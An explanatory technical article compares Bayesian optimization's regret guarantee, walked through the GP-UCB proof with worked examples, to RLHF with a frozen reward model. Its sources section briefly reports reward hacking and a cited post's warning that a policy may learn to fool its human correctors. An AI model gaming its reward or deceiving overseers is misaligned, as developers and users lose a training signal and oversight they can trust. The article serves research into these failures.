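# Why Bayesian optimization guarantees depend on querying the true objective, and what a fixed reward model lacks

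## What does Bayesian optimization do that reward-model training does not?

Bayesian optimization is a method for finding the highest value of a function when each evaluation takes a lot of money, time or effort. The function might be the profit from an advertisement, or the speed of a robot under a given control program. The method fits an easily computed statistical model to the few evaluations so far, uses the model to choose the next evaluation, and then refits the model to include the result. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of fitting large language models to human preferences, also uses an easily computed model in place of something harder to obtain, a person's judgment of how good an answer is. Both methods search for whatever scores highly under the model. Bayesian optimization then measures the true value of what the search found, but RLHF in its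 simplest form does not. An argument made in several fields is that this missing measurement causes some of RLHF's failures.

In both methods, the true objective, written f, is the function people actually want to maximize. A query is one evaluation of f at a chosen point, possibly with noise. A surrogate is a model, fitted to past queries, that predicts f at points not yet queried.

### Finding the hottest spot in a building

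*Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) uses the example of finding the hottest location in a building with temperature sensors, with data from 46 sensors at Intel Research Berkeley. Each location is a point x, the temperature there is f(x), and a query means switching on one sensor and reading it. Every reading drains a battery, so it is better to take fewer readings.

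The search can succeed with few readings because nearby places tend to have similar temperatures. The usual surrogate, a Gaussian process, puts numbers on this. It is a probability distribution over functions, and it gives every location a predicted mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). Close to past readings σ(x) is small, and far from them it is large. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Fit the Gaussian process to all the readings so far.
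2. Choose the location x_t with the highest value of μ(x) + √β_t · σ(x), where t counts the rounds and β_t sets how much weight the uncertainty gets.
3. Query the true objective there, which returns y_t = f(x_t) plus noise.
4. Add y_t to the data, update μ and σ everywhere, and go back to step 2.

Srinivas and colleagues call the rule in step 2 GP-UCB, short for Gaussian process upper confidence bound. Suppose that after a few readings there are two candidates for the next query. Beside the server room, the surrogate predicts 24 degrees with a standard deviation of 1. In a far corner, with no readings nearby, it predicts 22 degrees with a standard deviation of 3. If the standard deviation gets a weight of 2, the server room scores 26 and the corner 28, so the next query goes to the corner. The sensor there reads 19, three degrees below the prediction. After this one reading, the prediction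 for the corner drops to about 19 and its standard deviation shrinks, so the server room now has the higher score.

In this example, the error led to the measurement that corrected it. An overestimate raises a location's score, a high score leads the algorithm to query that location, and the reading lowers the estimate. Underestimates aren't corrected this way, because the algorithm doesn't query locations whose predictions are too low. For this reason, Srinivas and colleagues reject the simpler rule of always choosing the highest mean, which tends to get stuck on a minor peak. The σ term raises the scores of unvisited locations, so the algorithm still considers them. A rule that used only σ would waste readings by mapping the cold parts of the building as carefully as the hot ones.

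Regret measures how well such a search does. If x* is the hottest location, the regret of round t is f(x*) − f(x_t), the gap between the best point and the chosen one. If the true maximum is 25 degrees, the trip to the corner had a regret of 6. Cumulative regret, R_T, is the sum of these gaps over T rounds. Simple regret is the gap for the one point that the search finally recommends. If the search recommends the best point it visited, simple regret is at most the average, R_T/T. Under GP-UCB, that average shrinks toward zero with high probability, given assumptions about how smooth f is. Regret is calculated from f, not from the surrogate, so an inflated prediction does not lower it.

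Bayesian optimization is "safe" against a bad surrogate in the sense that it corrects the errors that steer the search. Individual queries can still do harm. The corner was a poor pick, and the rule deliberately makes picks like that to learn from them. In a building, such a query uses some battery power. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) points out that in drug discovery, one query may be a clinical trial.

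### Training a language model on human comparisons

In RLHF the thing that changes is a policy, meaning the system in training, seen as a distribution over outputs. Given a prompt, a language model assigns some probability to every possible answer. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe the basic procedure in three steps:

1. A starting policy, usually a language model with some earlier training on example answers, writes two answers to each of many prompts. A person marks the better one.
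2. Engineers train a reward model on these choices. This is a network that gives each answer a score, and so predicts how good people would find it.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm has the policy write new answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Step 2 scores answers using the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)). That probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A's score is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

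Human judgment stops after step 1. From then on, the reward model supplies every number that shapes the policy. A reward model is frozen if nobody adds new judgments while the policy trains. Wolf and colleagues observe that the basic procedure collects preferences only once, and that step 3 then moves the policy's answers away from those in the comparison data. The reward model ends up scoring kinds of text that the judges never saw. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, one round of comparisons covered 1,000 prompts, with a larger reward model standing in for the human judges, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps.

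Step 3 does include a brake. The quantity that the algorithm maximizes is usually

score − λ · log( π(answer) / π₀(answer) ),

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting policy, and λ sets the strength of the brake. The average of that logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the policy comes to favor answers that the starting policy rarely gave. An answer that has become ten times more likely costs about 2.3λ. Wolf and colleagues set λ to 0.0001 by default, so their brake was a light one. A heavier one would keep the policy closer to familiar text, but at no setting does the penalty carry any information about f. It limits how far the policy can follow the reward model's errors and leaves the errors as they are.

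The parts of the two methods correspond closely:

| | Bayesian optimization | RLHF with a frozen reward model |
|---|---|---|
| True objective f | Temperature at a location | How good an answer really is, as people judge it |
| Query | One sensor reading | One human comparison |
| Surrogate | Gaussian process | Reward model |
| What the search maximizes | μ(x) + √β_t · σ(x) | Score minus the KL penalty |
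| Where the queries fall | Wherever the search leads, round by round | On the starting policy's answers, before the search begins |
| What follows a promising find | A query there and an update | More training on the same scores |

Standard Bayesian optimization uses numerical scores, while reward-model training uses comparisons. This difference matters less than it seems to, because preference-based Bayesian optimization also uses comparisons. It also doesn't matter much that Bayesian optimization typically uses Gaussian processes and reward-model training uses neural networks. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) combines the two methods, using neural networks for both the policy and the reward model and making a limited number of preference queries during the search. On a five-dimensional test function, this hybrid reached the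 final accuracy of preference-based Bayesian optimization with 200 fewer queries.

According to *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021), which cites several earlier experiments, Bayesian optimization methods are also prone to proposing invalid inputs, unlike anything in the data, when they have only a fixed dataset, and their uncertainty estimates alone did not prevent this.

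RLHF can also keep updating its reward model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues built a system that did this for video games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). The policy learned from predicted rewards while people compared one- to two-second clips of its recent behavior and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. The system chose pairs of clips on which several copies of the reward model disagreed, a rough counterpart of the σ term. Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start, and concluded that feedback "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically." *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses the now common terms offline RLHF, which relies on a fixed set of preferences, and online RLHF, which refines the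 reward model and the policy together as new preferences come in. The argument about missing queries is an argument against offline RLHF.

### The argument and who has made it

Bayesian optimization can optimize an imperfect surrogate aggressively because it queries the true objective at the points it chooses, and the proof that regret stays low depends on those queries. Training a policy against a frozen reward model also optimizes an imperfect surrogate aggressively, but without querying the true objective. If the reward model scores some kind of answer too highly, training pushes the policy toward that kind of answer, and no new measurements correct the score.

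No single source makes this argument in full. Kim and colleagues come closest, in a review of methods that optimize from a fixed dataset. They describe this setting as a "zero-round" version of the query loop and warn that flawed predictions cannot be corrected without new data. They write that online methods explore uncertain regions to reduce the uncertainty, while offline methods tend to avoid those regions. They recommend the cautious offline methods for RLHF because reward models are uncertain and prone to reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. They base their argument on the surrogate being unreliable away from its data rather than on a regret theorem.

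Parts of this argument also appear in other fields. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed log of past behavior. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) discusses the absence of "corrective feedback" when the learner has no control over its data. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that errors are much more severe offline than online because continued interaction cannot correct them. Two recent papers on optimization from fixed data, *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) and *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026), start from the lack of queries.

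*AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, a post from the research organization FAR AI, describes the AI safety version of this problem. It starts from the premise that any helper model that supplies the training signal becomes a target, because the policy can earn reward by fooling it. The post says human correction helps when the reward model keeps training alongside the policy, but that the policy may find new flaws faster than people can correct them, or may learn to fool the people.

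Put together from these pieces, the argument makes three claims:

1. The regret guarantee of Bayesian optimization needs queries at points the search itself chooses.
2. Training against a frozen reward model has no such queries.
3. The policy therefore ends up exploiting the reward model's errors.

The claim that the guarantee depends on querying the true objective, f, is mathematical, so one can check it by finding the steps in the proof that use those queries and seeing what can still be proved without them. The claim would be wrong, or at least need rewording, if the guarantee still held with a good enough prior (the assumptions about f made before seeing any data) in place of the queries, or with most of the queries skipped.

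The comparisons from step 1 are genuine, noisy queries of the true objective. By definition, a frozen reward model gets no further judgments on the answers that the policy reaches later. How much this hurts depends on coverage, meaning how well the measured data represent the region where the optimizer ends up. Freezing is also a matter of degree. Christiano and colleagues updated their reward model during training, but people gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions, so the reward model still supplied nearly all of the training signal, and it stayed fixed between updates.

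Losing the guarantee doesn't mean that the policy will exploit the reward model's errors, because the model may happen to be accurate where the policy goes, or training may stop early. But the *AISC team report*, from a 2023 AI Safety Camp project, gives a general reason to expect some disappointment. Even if the errors in a score average zero at every fixed point, the point with the highest score will tend to have a positive error. If a hundred equally good answers are scored with independent, normally distributed errors, the winner is the one with the highest error, which is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero. With ten thousand answers, the figure is about 3.9.

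But this selection effect only means that the winner is worse than its score suggests. In the example all the answers are equally good, so choosing the top one does no damage. Overoptimization is a stronger effect, in which further training raises the score while the true objective falls. It requires particular kinds of error, such as errors that grow far from the comparison data or that favor worse answers. To find out whether real reward models have such errors, an experimenter has to freeze a reward model, train a policy hard against it and measure the true objective separately, then repeat the run with fresh comparisons and see whether the true objective falls less.

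## Where does the regret guarantee use the real objective?

Srinivas and colleagues' proof of their basic theorem for GP-UCB uses the measurements of f in two ways. Measuring at each queried location shrinks the surrogate's uncertainty, and the measured values keep its predictions close to f. If either is missing, the proof fails, at a different step in each case.

### The theorem

The basic theorem covers a finite set of points D, such as the 46 sensor locations in the building. It assumes that f is a random draw from a Gaussian process with mean zero and a known kernel. The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between f(x) and f(x′), so it determines how much a reading at one point helps predict the value at another. The theorem also assumes that k(x, x) is at most 1, so the surrogate starts with a variance of at most 1 everywhere. Each query returns f(x_t) plus normally distributed noise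 with a known variance s².

Choose a small failure probability δ, and set the weight on the uncertainty by

β_t = 2 · log( |D| · t² · π² / (6δ) ),

where |D| is the number of points. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the cumulative regret of GP-UCB satisfies

R_T ≤ √( C₁ · T · β_T · γ_T ) for every T, where C₁ = 8 / log(1 + 1/s²).

The quantity γ_T is the largest information gain possible from T queries. Since β_T grows only logarithmically with T, the average regret R_T/T goes to zero if γ_T grows slowly enough.

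*Parallelizing Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Desautels, Krause and Burdick, 2012) divides the proof into three parts: the surrogate's confidence intervals contain f, the width of the interval at the chosen point limits the regret, and the widths shrink quickly. Srinivas and colleagues prove these parts in Lemmas 5.1 to 5.4.

### The intervals contain f

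Before round t, the surrogate assigns every point x the interval

μ_{t−1}(x) ± √β_t · σ_{t−1}(x),

where the subscript means that the surrogate has seen the first t − 1 readings. By Lemma 5.1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true value f(x) lies inside this interval at every point and in every round.

The proof first considers a single point x. Given the readings so far, f(x) has a normal distribution with mean μ_{t−1}(x) and standard deviation σ_{t−1}(x). A normal variable is more than c standard deviations from its mean with probability at most exp(−c²/2). With c = √β_t, the probability that f(x) is that far from its mean is at most 6δ / (|D| t² π²). Summing this bound over all |D| points gives 6δ / (π² t²), and summing that over all rounds gives δ, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6.

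The intervals have to hold at every point at once because the highest of many scores tends to have a positive error. Among a hundred equally good answers, the highest-scoring one has an average error of 2.5 standard deviations. For a hundred points and δ = 0.1, √β_t starts well above that, at about 3.8. For the 46 sensors, √β_t would rise from 3.6 in round 1 to 5.3 in round 46.

The real objective enters through the condition "given the readings so far". The normal distribution above is correct for f(x) only if y_1, …, y_{t−1} are readings of f with the assumed noise. The readings don't have to be recent, and Lemma 5.1 holds for any number of them. With no readings, the intervals are those of the prior.

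### The width of the interval limits the regret

Suppose that the intervals do contain f. GP-UCB chooses the point x_t whose interval has the highest upper end. The best point x* has an interval too, and its upper end can't be higher than that of x_t. So

f(x*) ≤ μ_{t−1}(x*) + √β_t · σ_{t−1}(x*) ≤ μ_{t−1}(x_t) + √β_t · σ_{t−1}(x_t).

The value at the chosen point is no lower than the bottom of its own interval:

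f(x_t) ≥ μ_{t−1}(x_t) − √β_t · σ_{t−1}(x_t).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives Lemma 5.2, which limits the regret of the round to the full width of the interval at x_t:

r_t ≤ 2√β_t · σ_{t−1}(x_t).

In the building example, the interval for the far corner was 22 ± 2 × 3 degrees, or 16 to 28. If all the intervals held, no place in the building was hotter than 28 and the corner was no colder than 16, so the regret could not exceed 12. The actual regret was 6.

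This step is algebra and uses no measurement. It works for any surrogate whose intervals contain f, including a frozen one. The rest of the proof relies on σ at the best point having dropped out, which leaves a bound that involves only the uncertainty at x_t, where the next reading will be taken.

### The intervals get narrower

The remaining task is to show that the widths add up to something small. Lemma 5.3 expresses the information gain of the queries through the standard deviations at the chosen points:

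information gain = ½ · Σ log( 1 + σ²_{t−1}(x_t) / s² ), summed over t = 1, …, T.

A query adds a lot to this sum if the surrogate's uncertainty at that point was large, and almost nothing if the uncertainty was already much smaller than the noise.

Lemma 5.4 turns this into a limit on the widths. Because σ² never exceeds 1, each σ²_{t−1}(x_t) is at most log(1 + σ²_{t−1}(x_t)/s²) divided by log(1 + 1/s²). The squared standard deviations therefore add up to at most 2γ_T / log(1 + 1/s²). By Lemma 5.2, each squared regret is at most 4β_T times the squared standard deviation, so

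Σ r_t² ≤ C₁ · β_T · γ_T.

The last step of the proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that the square of a sum of T numbers is at most T times the sum of their squares. Therefore R_T² ≤ T · C₁ · β_T · γ_T, and taking the square root gives the theorem's bound.

Lemma 5.3 is the step in the proof that requires each chosen point to be queried and added to the data. The standard deviation in round t takes account of the queries at x_1, …, x_{t−1}, so the interval at a point narrows if the algorithm keeps choosing it. In the extreme case where the algorithm chooses the same point every time, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the variance there after n readings is 1/(1 + 4n), which runs 1, 0.2, 0.11, 0.08 and so on. The standard deviations add up to about 10 over 100 rounds and about 100 over 10,000 rounds, so their average falls from 0.1 to 0.01. *Improved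 Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) gives the information gain for this case as ½ · log(1 + T/s²), where T is the number of queries and s² is the noise variance. This is about 3 after 100 queries and 5.3 after 10,000.

Queries are enough only if the values at different points are related. If every value were independent with a prior variance of 1, then T readings at T different points would have an information gain of (T/2) · log(1 + 1/s²). The theorem would then give R_T ≤ 2T√β_T, which is no better than choosing a new point blindly each time. The kernel prevents this by letting one reading narrow the intervals at nearby points. For the squared exponential kernel, which describes very smooth functions on a d-dimensional space, Srinivas and colleagues show that γ_T grows no faster than (log T)^(d+1).

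Their original bound was quite loose for the rougher Matérn kernels, and later work has tightened it a good deal. In two dimensions with a smoothness parameter of 3.5, it allowed regret to grow like T^0.73. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, lowered the exponent to 0.61 by finding a better bound on γ_T. Iwazaki then lowered it to 0.5 by using the fact that GP-UCB's queries gather around the maximum, which keeps their information gain well below the worst case. Ignoring logarithmic factors, cutting the bound on average regret tenfold takes about 5,000 times as many rounds with an exponent of 0.73, 370 times as many with 0.61, and 100 times as many with 0.5. All of these results assume that the algorithm measures f itself in every round.

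### What the location and the value each contribute

The surrogate's formulas show how the two parts of a query separate. After T readings,

μ_T(x) = k_T(x)ᵀ (K_T + s²I)⁻¹ y_T

σ²_T(x) = k(x, x) − k_T(x)ᵀ (K_T + s²I)⁻¹ k_T(x).

Here k_T(x) lists the covariances between x and the points already queried, K_T is the table of covariances among those points, I is the identity matrix, and y_T lists the readings. The readings appear in the formula for μ but not in the formula for σ, so the variance depends only on where the observations are, as Desautels and colleagues point out. A reading of 19 degrees in the corner narrows the interval there as much as a reading of 30 would. Srinivas and colleagues note that a rule which always picks the point with the largest σ could therefore choose all its points without evaluating f.

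There are then two ways to do without real measurements, and they break different parts of the proof:

| Part of the proof | No new data after round n | Made-up values entered as data |
|---|---|---|
| The intervals contain f | Still holds | Fails |
| Regret is at most the width, if the intervals contain f | Still holds | Holds, but no longer applies |
| The widths shrink | Fails | Still holds |

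Made-up values can shrink the confidence interval until it excludes the true value. Suppose a point B has a true value of −0.5, and the surrogate predicts 1.5 there with a standard deviation of 1. With a weight of 2 on the standard deviation, the interval runs from −0.5 to 3.5 and just includes the true value. If we enter the surrogate's own prediction of 1.5 as a reading with noise variance 0.25, instead of querying B, the mean stays at 1.5 and the variance drops to 0.2. The interval then runs from 0.61 to 2.39, which excludes the true value. After ten such entries it runs from 1.19 to 1.81. The information gain formula would still give a sizeable total, because it doesn't depend on the values of the readings. But the entries add no information about the objective at B, so a narrow interval there no longer implies low regret.

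Ginsbourger, Le Riche and Carraro (2010) ran into this problem in *Kriging is well-suited to parallelize optimization*. They wanted to choose ten points before evaluating any of them. One of their methods, Kriging Believer, picks a point, records the model's prediction there as if it were a measurement, and then picks the next. (Kriging is another name for Gaussian process prediction.) They tried it on a standard test function whose minimum is about 0.4, starting from nine measured points with a lowest value of 9.5. The model predicted a value far too low near the first chosen point. Recording the prediction as a measurement did not correct the error, so the method chose all but one of its points in the same area. None of the ten points improved on 9.5 when measured on the real function.

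Another of their methods also used made-up values but did much better. It entered the lowest value measured so far, 9.5, at every pending point, and its ten points improved the result by 8.37 out of a possible 9.1 or so. Since 9.5 was higher than the model's overoptimistic prediction, entering it happened to push the estimate in the right direction and sent the search elsewhere. Made-up data can therefore help to spread out a set of queries, but whether it helps or hurts depends on the model's errors, and only the real evaluations showed which it had done. Desautels and colleagues handle the same problem in their batch method by widening the confidence intervals until the missing readings arrive.

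Made-up values can also do harm when the search keeps making real queries. Chen and Tong (2026), in *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Machine Learning Predictions*, simulated a search that used both real queries, which returned f with noise, and a predictor that could supply many more values. The predictor was right about the general shape of f, but between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 they flipped its sign, so it rated good points as bad and bad points as good. When they added the predictions to GP-UCB's data, regret was fairly low at first, but the surrogate stayed biased toward the region the predictor favored and missed the true optimum. The run had 200 real queries and 1,000 predictions at each of 1,000 grid points. If a surrogate treats each prediction as a reading of f with the same noise as a real one, one real reading at a grid point has a thousandth of the weight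 of the predictions there.

Chen and Tong's own algorithm pairs every real reading with a prediction, uses the pairs to estimate how the two are related in each region, and adjusts for the difference. It found the optimum, and its regret bound grows at the same rate as GP-UCB's, with a smaller constant. At a correlation of 0.8 between predictor and truth, even unlimited predictions would lower the bound by at most 40%. How fast the bound grows still depends on the information gain from real queries.

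### What happens when the queries stop

A frozen reward model belongs in the middle column of the table. It has genuine data, but no more of it. Suppose that an optimizer makes n real queries and then continues to choose points without measuring them. From then on, μ_n and σ_n are fixed. One value of β is enough for all later rounds, since the intervals no longer change, and the rule picks the same point x̂ every time. The intervals still contain f with high probability, and the regret of each round is still at most the width at x̂. But that width is now a constant, so

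R_T ≤ √( C₁ · n · β_n · γ_n ) + (T − n) · 2√β · σ_n(x̂).

The second term grows in proportion to T. For the single point with a prior variance of 1, the standard deviations over 10,000 rounds would add up to 10,000 instead of 100. The actual regret also grows in proportion to T, because the optimizer loses f(x*) − f(x̂) in every round, unless x̂ happens to be the best point.

The example with B works out as follows. Add a point A with a true value of 0.7, for which the surrogate predicts 0.8.

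| Point | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| B | 1.5 | −0.5 |

An optimizer that picks the option with the highest prediction chooses B. If the surrogate is frozen, the optimizer chooses B again in every later round and loses 0.7 − (−0.5) = 1.2 each time, or 120 after a hundred rounds. In RLHF, B would be a kind of answer that the reward model scores far too high.

Now let the optimizer query B once, and suppose the reading is −0.5. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the reading counts four times as much as the prediction. The new estimate is

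(1 × 1.5 + 4 × (−0.5)) / (1 + 4) = −0.1.

That is below 0.8, so the optimizer goes back to A and stays there. Its total regret is 1.2, however long it runs. The estimate of −0.1 is still 0.4 too high, but that error no longer changes the choice. Noise would rarely have changed the outcome either, because any reading below 0.625 sends the optimizer back to A, and only about 1.2% of readings of B are higher. Even then, the optimizer would pick B again and get another reading.

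*DisCor* (2020) describes the same kind of correction in Q-learning, which trains a network to predict how much reward will follow each action. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) warns that the results can be "catastrophic" without this correction, because an inflated prediction for one action can also raise the predictions for similar actions.

But *DisCor* also describes a case where fresh experience does not help. Q-learning usually computes its training target from the network's own earlier prediction of later rewards. If that prediction is wrong, the agent can observe the same step any number of times without correcting the error. In the GP-UCB proof's terms, part of the "reading" comes from the surrogate, as in Kriging Believer.

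The limit on a single choice, 2√β · σ_n(x̂), remains valid after the queries stop, and it may be small if the first n queries happened to cover the area around x̂. Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, study an optimizer that has a fixed set of randomly located readings and picks the point with the highest prediction. They prove a limit on its shortfall that depends on the largest standard deviation among the candidate points. So real readings from before the search can be enough if they cover everywhere the search might go. GP-UCB doesn't need that coverage in advance, because it collects readings wherever it searches. The argument's first claim therefore needs a small correction. Some real data is necessary, but the optimizer has to choose the locations itself only when the data it starts with leaves gaps.

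### Queries correct overestimates, and optimism finds underestimates

In the example with A and B, the optimizer always queried the point with the highest prediction, and one query corrected the surrogate's error because the error was an overestimate. Suppose a third point, C, has a true value of 1.0, but the surrogate predicts 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.5. After ruling out B, the optimizer queries A, and its measurements confirm a value of about 0.7. Because this is higher than 0.4, it keeps querying A and never tries C. Each round adds 0.3 to its regret, so the total grows in proportion to T even though every round provides a real measurement.

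GP-UCB would find C. With a weight of 2, C scores 0.4 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.4. If the standard deviation at A is 0.1, A scores 1.0, so C gets a query, and a few readings near 1.0 raise its estimate above A's. The proof shows the difference too. For an optimizer that picks the point x̂ with the highest mean, the argument of Lemma 5.2 gives only

regret ≤ √β · ( σ(x*) + σ(x̂) ).

The bound now includes σ(x*), the uncertainty at the best point. Queries at x̂ shrink σ(x̂), but they don't shrink σ(x*) if x̂ is far from x*. Choosing points by the upper end of the interval removes σ(x*) from the bound, leaving only uncertainty that the queries reduce.

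Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out exactly when an optimizer without optimism gets stuck. They consider a finite set of options and a finite list of functions that f might be. The optimizer gets a noisy reading of each option it picks, finds the function on the list that best fits all its readings, and then picks the option where that function is highest. It can get stuck if the list contains what they call a decoy, a false function that is highest at some inferior option and equals f there. In the example, a function that assigns 0.7 to A and 0.4 to C would be a decoy. Further readings of A can't rule it out, because its value for A is correct.

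Slivkins and colleagues prove that if there is a decoy, an optimizer that starts with one reading per option has some chance of choosing the inferior option forever, so its expected regret grows in proportion to time. Without a decoy, regret grows only logarithmically. For example, there would be no decoy with A and C if the optimizer knew that their values add up to 1.7, because learning that A is worth 0.7 would reveal that C is worth 1.0. In the problems the paper examines, nearly every instance has a decoy when f is linear or when the optimizer knows only a limit on how steeply f can change. The proof guarantees only a minimum chance of getting stuck, which may be tiny, so it does not show that getting stuck is common.

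In RLHF, then, fresh judgments on the policy's own answers would mainly correct the reward model's overestimates. Standard RLHF has no σ term to draw the policy toward answers that the reward model underrates. The policy still produces some of these answers because it samples at random, but training against the reward model makes them rarer.

### The other assumptions

Besides real queries and optimism, the theorem requires the surrogate to have the right kernel, including the right length scale, which is the distance over which values stay similar. In practice people usually fit the length scale to the readings, and *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Ziomek, Adachi and Osborne, 2024) shows how this can fail. In its example, five readings from a smooth stretch of f lead to a length scale too long to allow for a narrow peak at 0.3, and the optimizer keeps choosing 1 instead.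 The function must also be simple enough for the kernel. The basic theorem ensures this by assuming that f is a random draw from the Gaussian process. Srinivas and colleagues also prove a version for a fixed f, which requires a limit on how rough f is relative to the kernel, as measured by a norm. Finally, β must be large enough for the intervals to contain f, though the best value in practice may be smaller than the one in the proof. Srinivas and colleagues got better results in their simulations after dividing β by five.

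If the kernel can't represent f exactly, real queries no longer bring the average regret down to zero. Let ε be the largest gap, at any point, between f and some well-behaved function that the kernel can represent. Maran and Szepesvári prove that, under some conditions on the kernel, a variant of GP-UCB that splits the search space into regions has regret after n rounds of at most order √(γ_n · n) + n · ε, up to logarithmic factors. The earlier bound had an extra factor of √γ_n in the second term. *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2021) cites a proof that, for linear models, standard algorithms can't avoid a loss of order ε per round.

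The regret bound therefore grows in proportion to time for both a misspecified surrogate with queries and a frozen one, but the rates can be very different. With queries, the loss per round settles at around ε, which is small if some function in the model class fits f closely. With a frozen surrogate, the limit stays at 2√β · σ_n(x̂) even if the kernel is exactly right.

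## Could a correct prior replace the queries?

If an optimizer starts with a correct prior over f and chooses the point with the highest expected value, that point will on average be exactly as good as predicted, even if the optimizer never takes another measurement. This is the most serious objection to the argument about missing queries. It suggests that a frozen reward model fails because its prior is wrong, and that a better prior would fix the problem.

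### Why correct predictions survive selection

Ordinary estimates do not behave this way, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their example, an analyst chooses among three options that are all worth 0 by picking the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased and has a standard deviation of 1. On average, the estimate for the chosen option exceeds its true value by 0.85.

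To see why correct beliefs escape the curse, let D stand for everything the optimizer has observed, such as all the human comparisons behind a reward model. Let m(x) = E[f(x) | D] be the expected value of f at x given those data, and let x̂ be the point where m is highest. The optimizer works out x̂ from D alone, so given D, x̂ is just one particular point, and the definition of m applies to it as it does to any other:

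E[f(x̂) | D] = m(x̂).

Averaging both sides over all the data that the optimizer might have seen gives E[f(x̂)] = E[m(x̂)], so the expected disappointment is zero.

An unbiased estimate U(x) satisfies a different equation, E[U(x) | f] = f(x), where f is fixed and the average is over the noise. The equation holds for any x chosen in advance, but it need not hold for the point with the highest estimate, because which point that is depends on the noise. Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to turn such estimates into expected values. The analyst assigns a prior distribution to the true values, describes how accurate the estimates are, applies Bayes' rule, and ranks the options by the results.

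The first equation also rules out overoptimization, on average. If the optimizer searches harder and finds a point where m is higher, the expected true value rises by the same amount. No other way of choosing a point from the same data does better in expectation, because m is no higher at any other point than at x̂.

The calculation has to use all the data. *Demystifying the bias from selective inference* (Lu and Deng, 2016) gives an example with ten treatments whose true values have a variance of 1, half of it from a component that all ten share. The measurements have a noise standard deviation of 2. Suppose the best-looking treatment scores 3.25. That score alone implies an expected true value of 3.25/5 = 0.65, but winners with that score have an average true value of only 0.40. The nine lower scores are evidence that the shared component is lower than the winner's score suggests. Applying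 Bayes' rule to all ten scores removes the bias.

### A thousand options

Now suppose there are 1,000 options whose true values are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The optimizer receives a proxy score for each option, which is the true value plus independent normal noise with the same mean and standard deviation. The true values and the noise contribute equally to the variance of the scores, so the expected true value of an option, given its score, is half that score.

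The top score averages about 4.58. The true value of that option averages about 2.29, as the Bayesian calculation predicts. Someone who treated the scores as true values would pick the same option but overestimate its value by about 2.29 on average.

But the best of the 1,000 options is worth about 3.24 on average, so the correct prior removes the disappointment but leaves a regret of about 0.95. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, explains that regret depends only on which option the experimenter selects, not on the estimate attached to it. Smith and Winkler's three equal options give the reverse result, a disappointment of 0.85 and no regret. When the true values are 1 apart, the analyst has both, picking the best option 73% of the time and facing an expected disappointment of 0.54. Smith and Winkler first published that last figure as 0.22 because of a simulation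 error, and corrected it in 2007. The statistician Andrew Gelman also writes in his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse lies in an over-optimistic estimate, not in bad decisions.

If the optimizer uses queries to measure the ten highest-scoring options exactly and takes the best, it gets about 3.0 on average, and regret falls from 0.95 to roughly 0.24. Even perfect beliefs about the original scores couldn't achieve this, because those scores lack the information needed to tell the ten options apart.

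The disappointment averages zero across many problems, each with its own f and its own noise. Within one problem, the winner's true value varies around the prediction with a standard deviation of about 0.71, so about one winner in six is worth less than 1.6. A developer who trains one policy against one frozen reward model gets only one draw from this distribution, and the result affects every user of the policy.

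### What a query reveals about a wrong prior

Now suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 3, but the optimizer still assumes 1. It keeps halving the scores when it should divide them by ten.

| Average over many problems | Noise really 1, assumed 1 | Noise really 3, assumed 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Top proxy score | 4.58 | 10.25 |
| Predicted true value of that option | 2.29 | 5.13 |
| Actual true value of that option | 2.29 | 1.03 |
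| Disappointment | 0 | 4.10 |
| Regret | 0.95 | 2.22 |

The optimizer predicts about 5.1 and gets about 1.0. One exact measurement of the winner would typically come out 4.1 below the prediction, which is almost six times the assumed standard deviation of 0.71. If the optimizer's assumptions were right, a reading that low would have a probability of about three in a billion. Queries therefore expose a wrong prior as well as reducing regret. A correct prior would make that check unnecessary, but someone has to know that the prior is correct.

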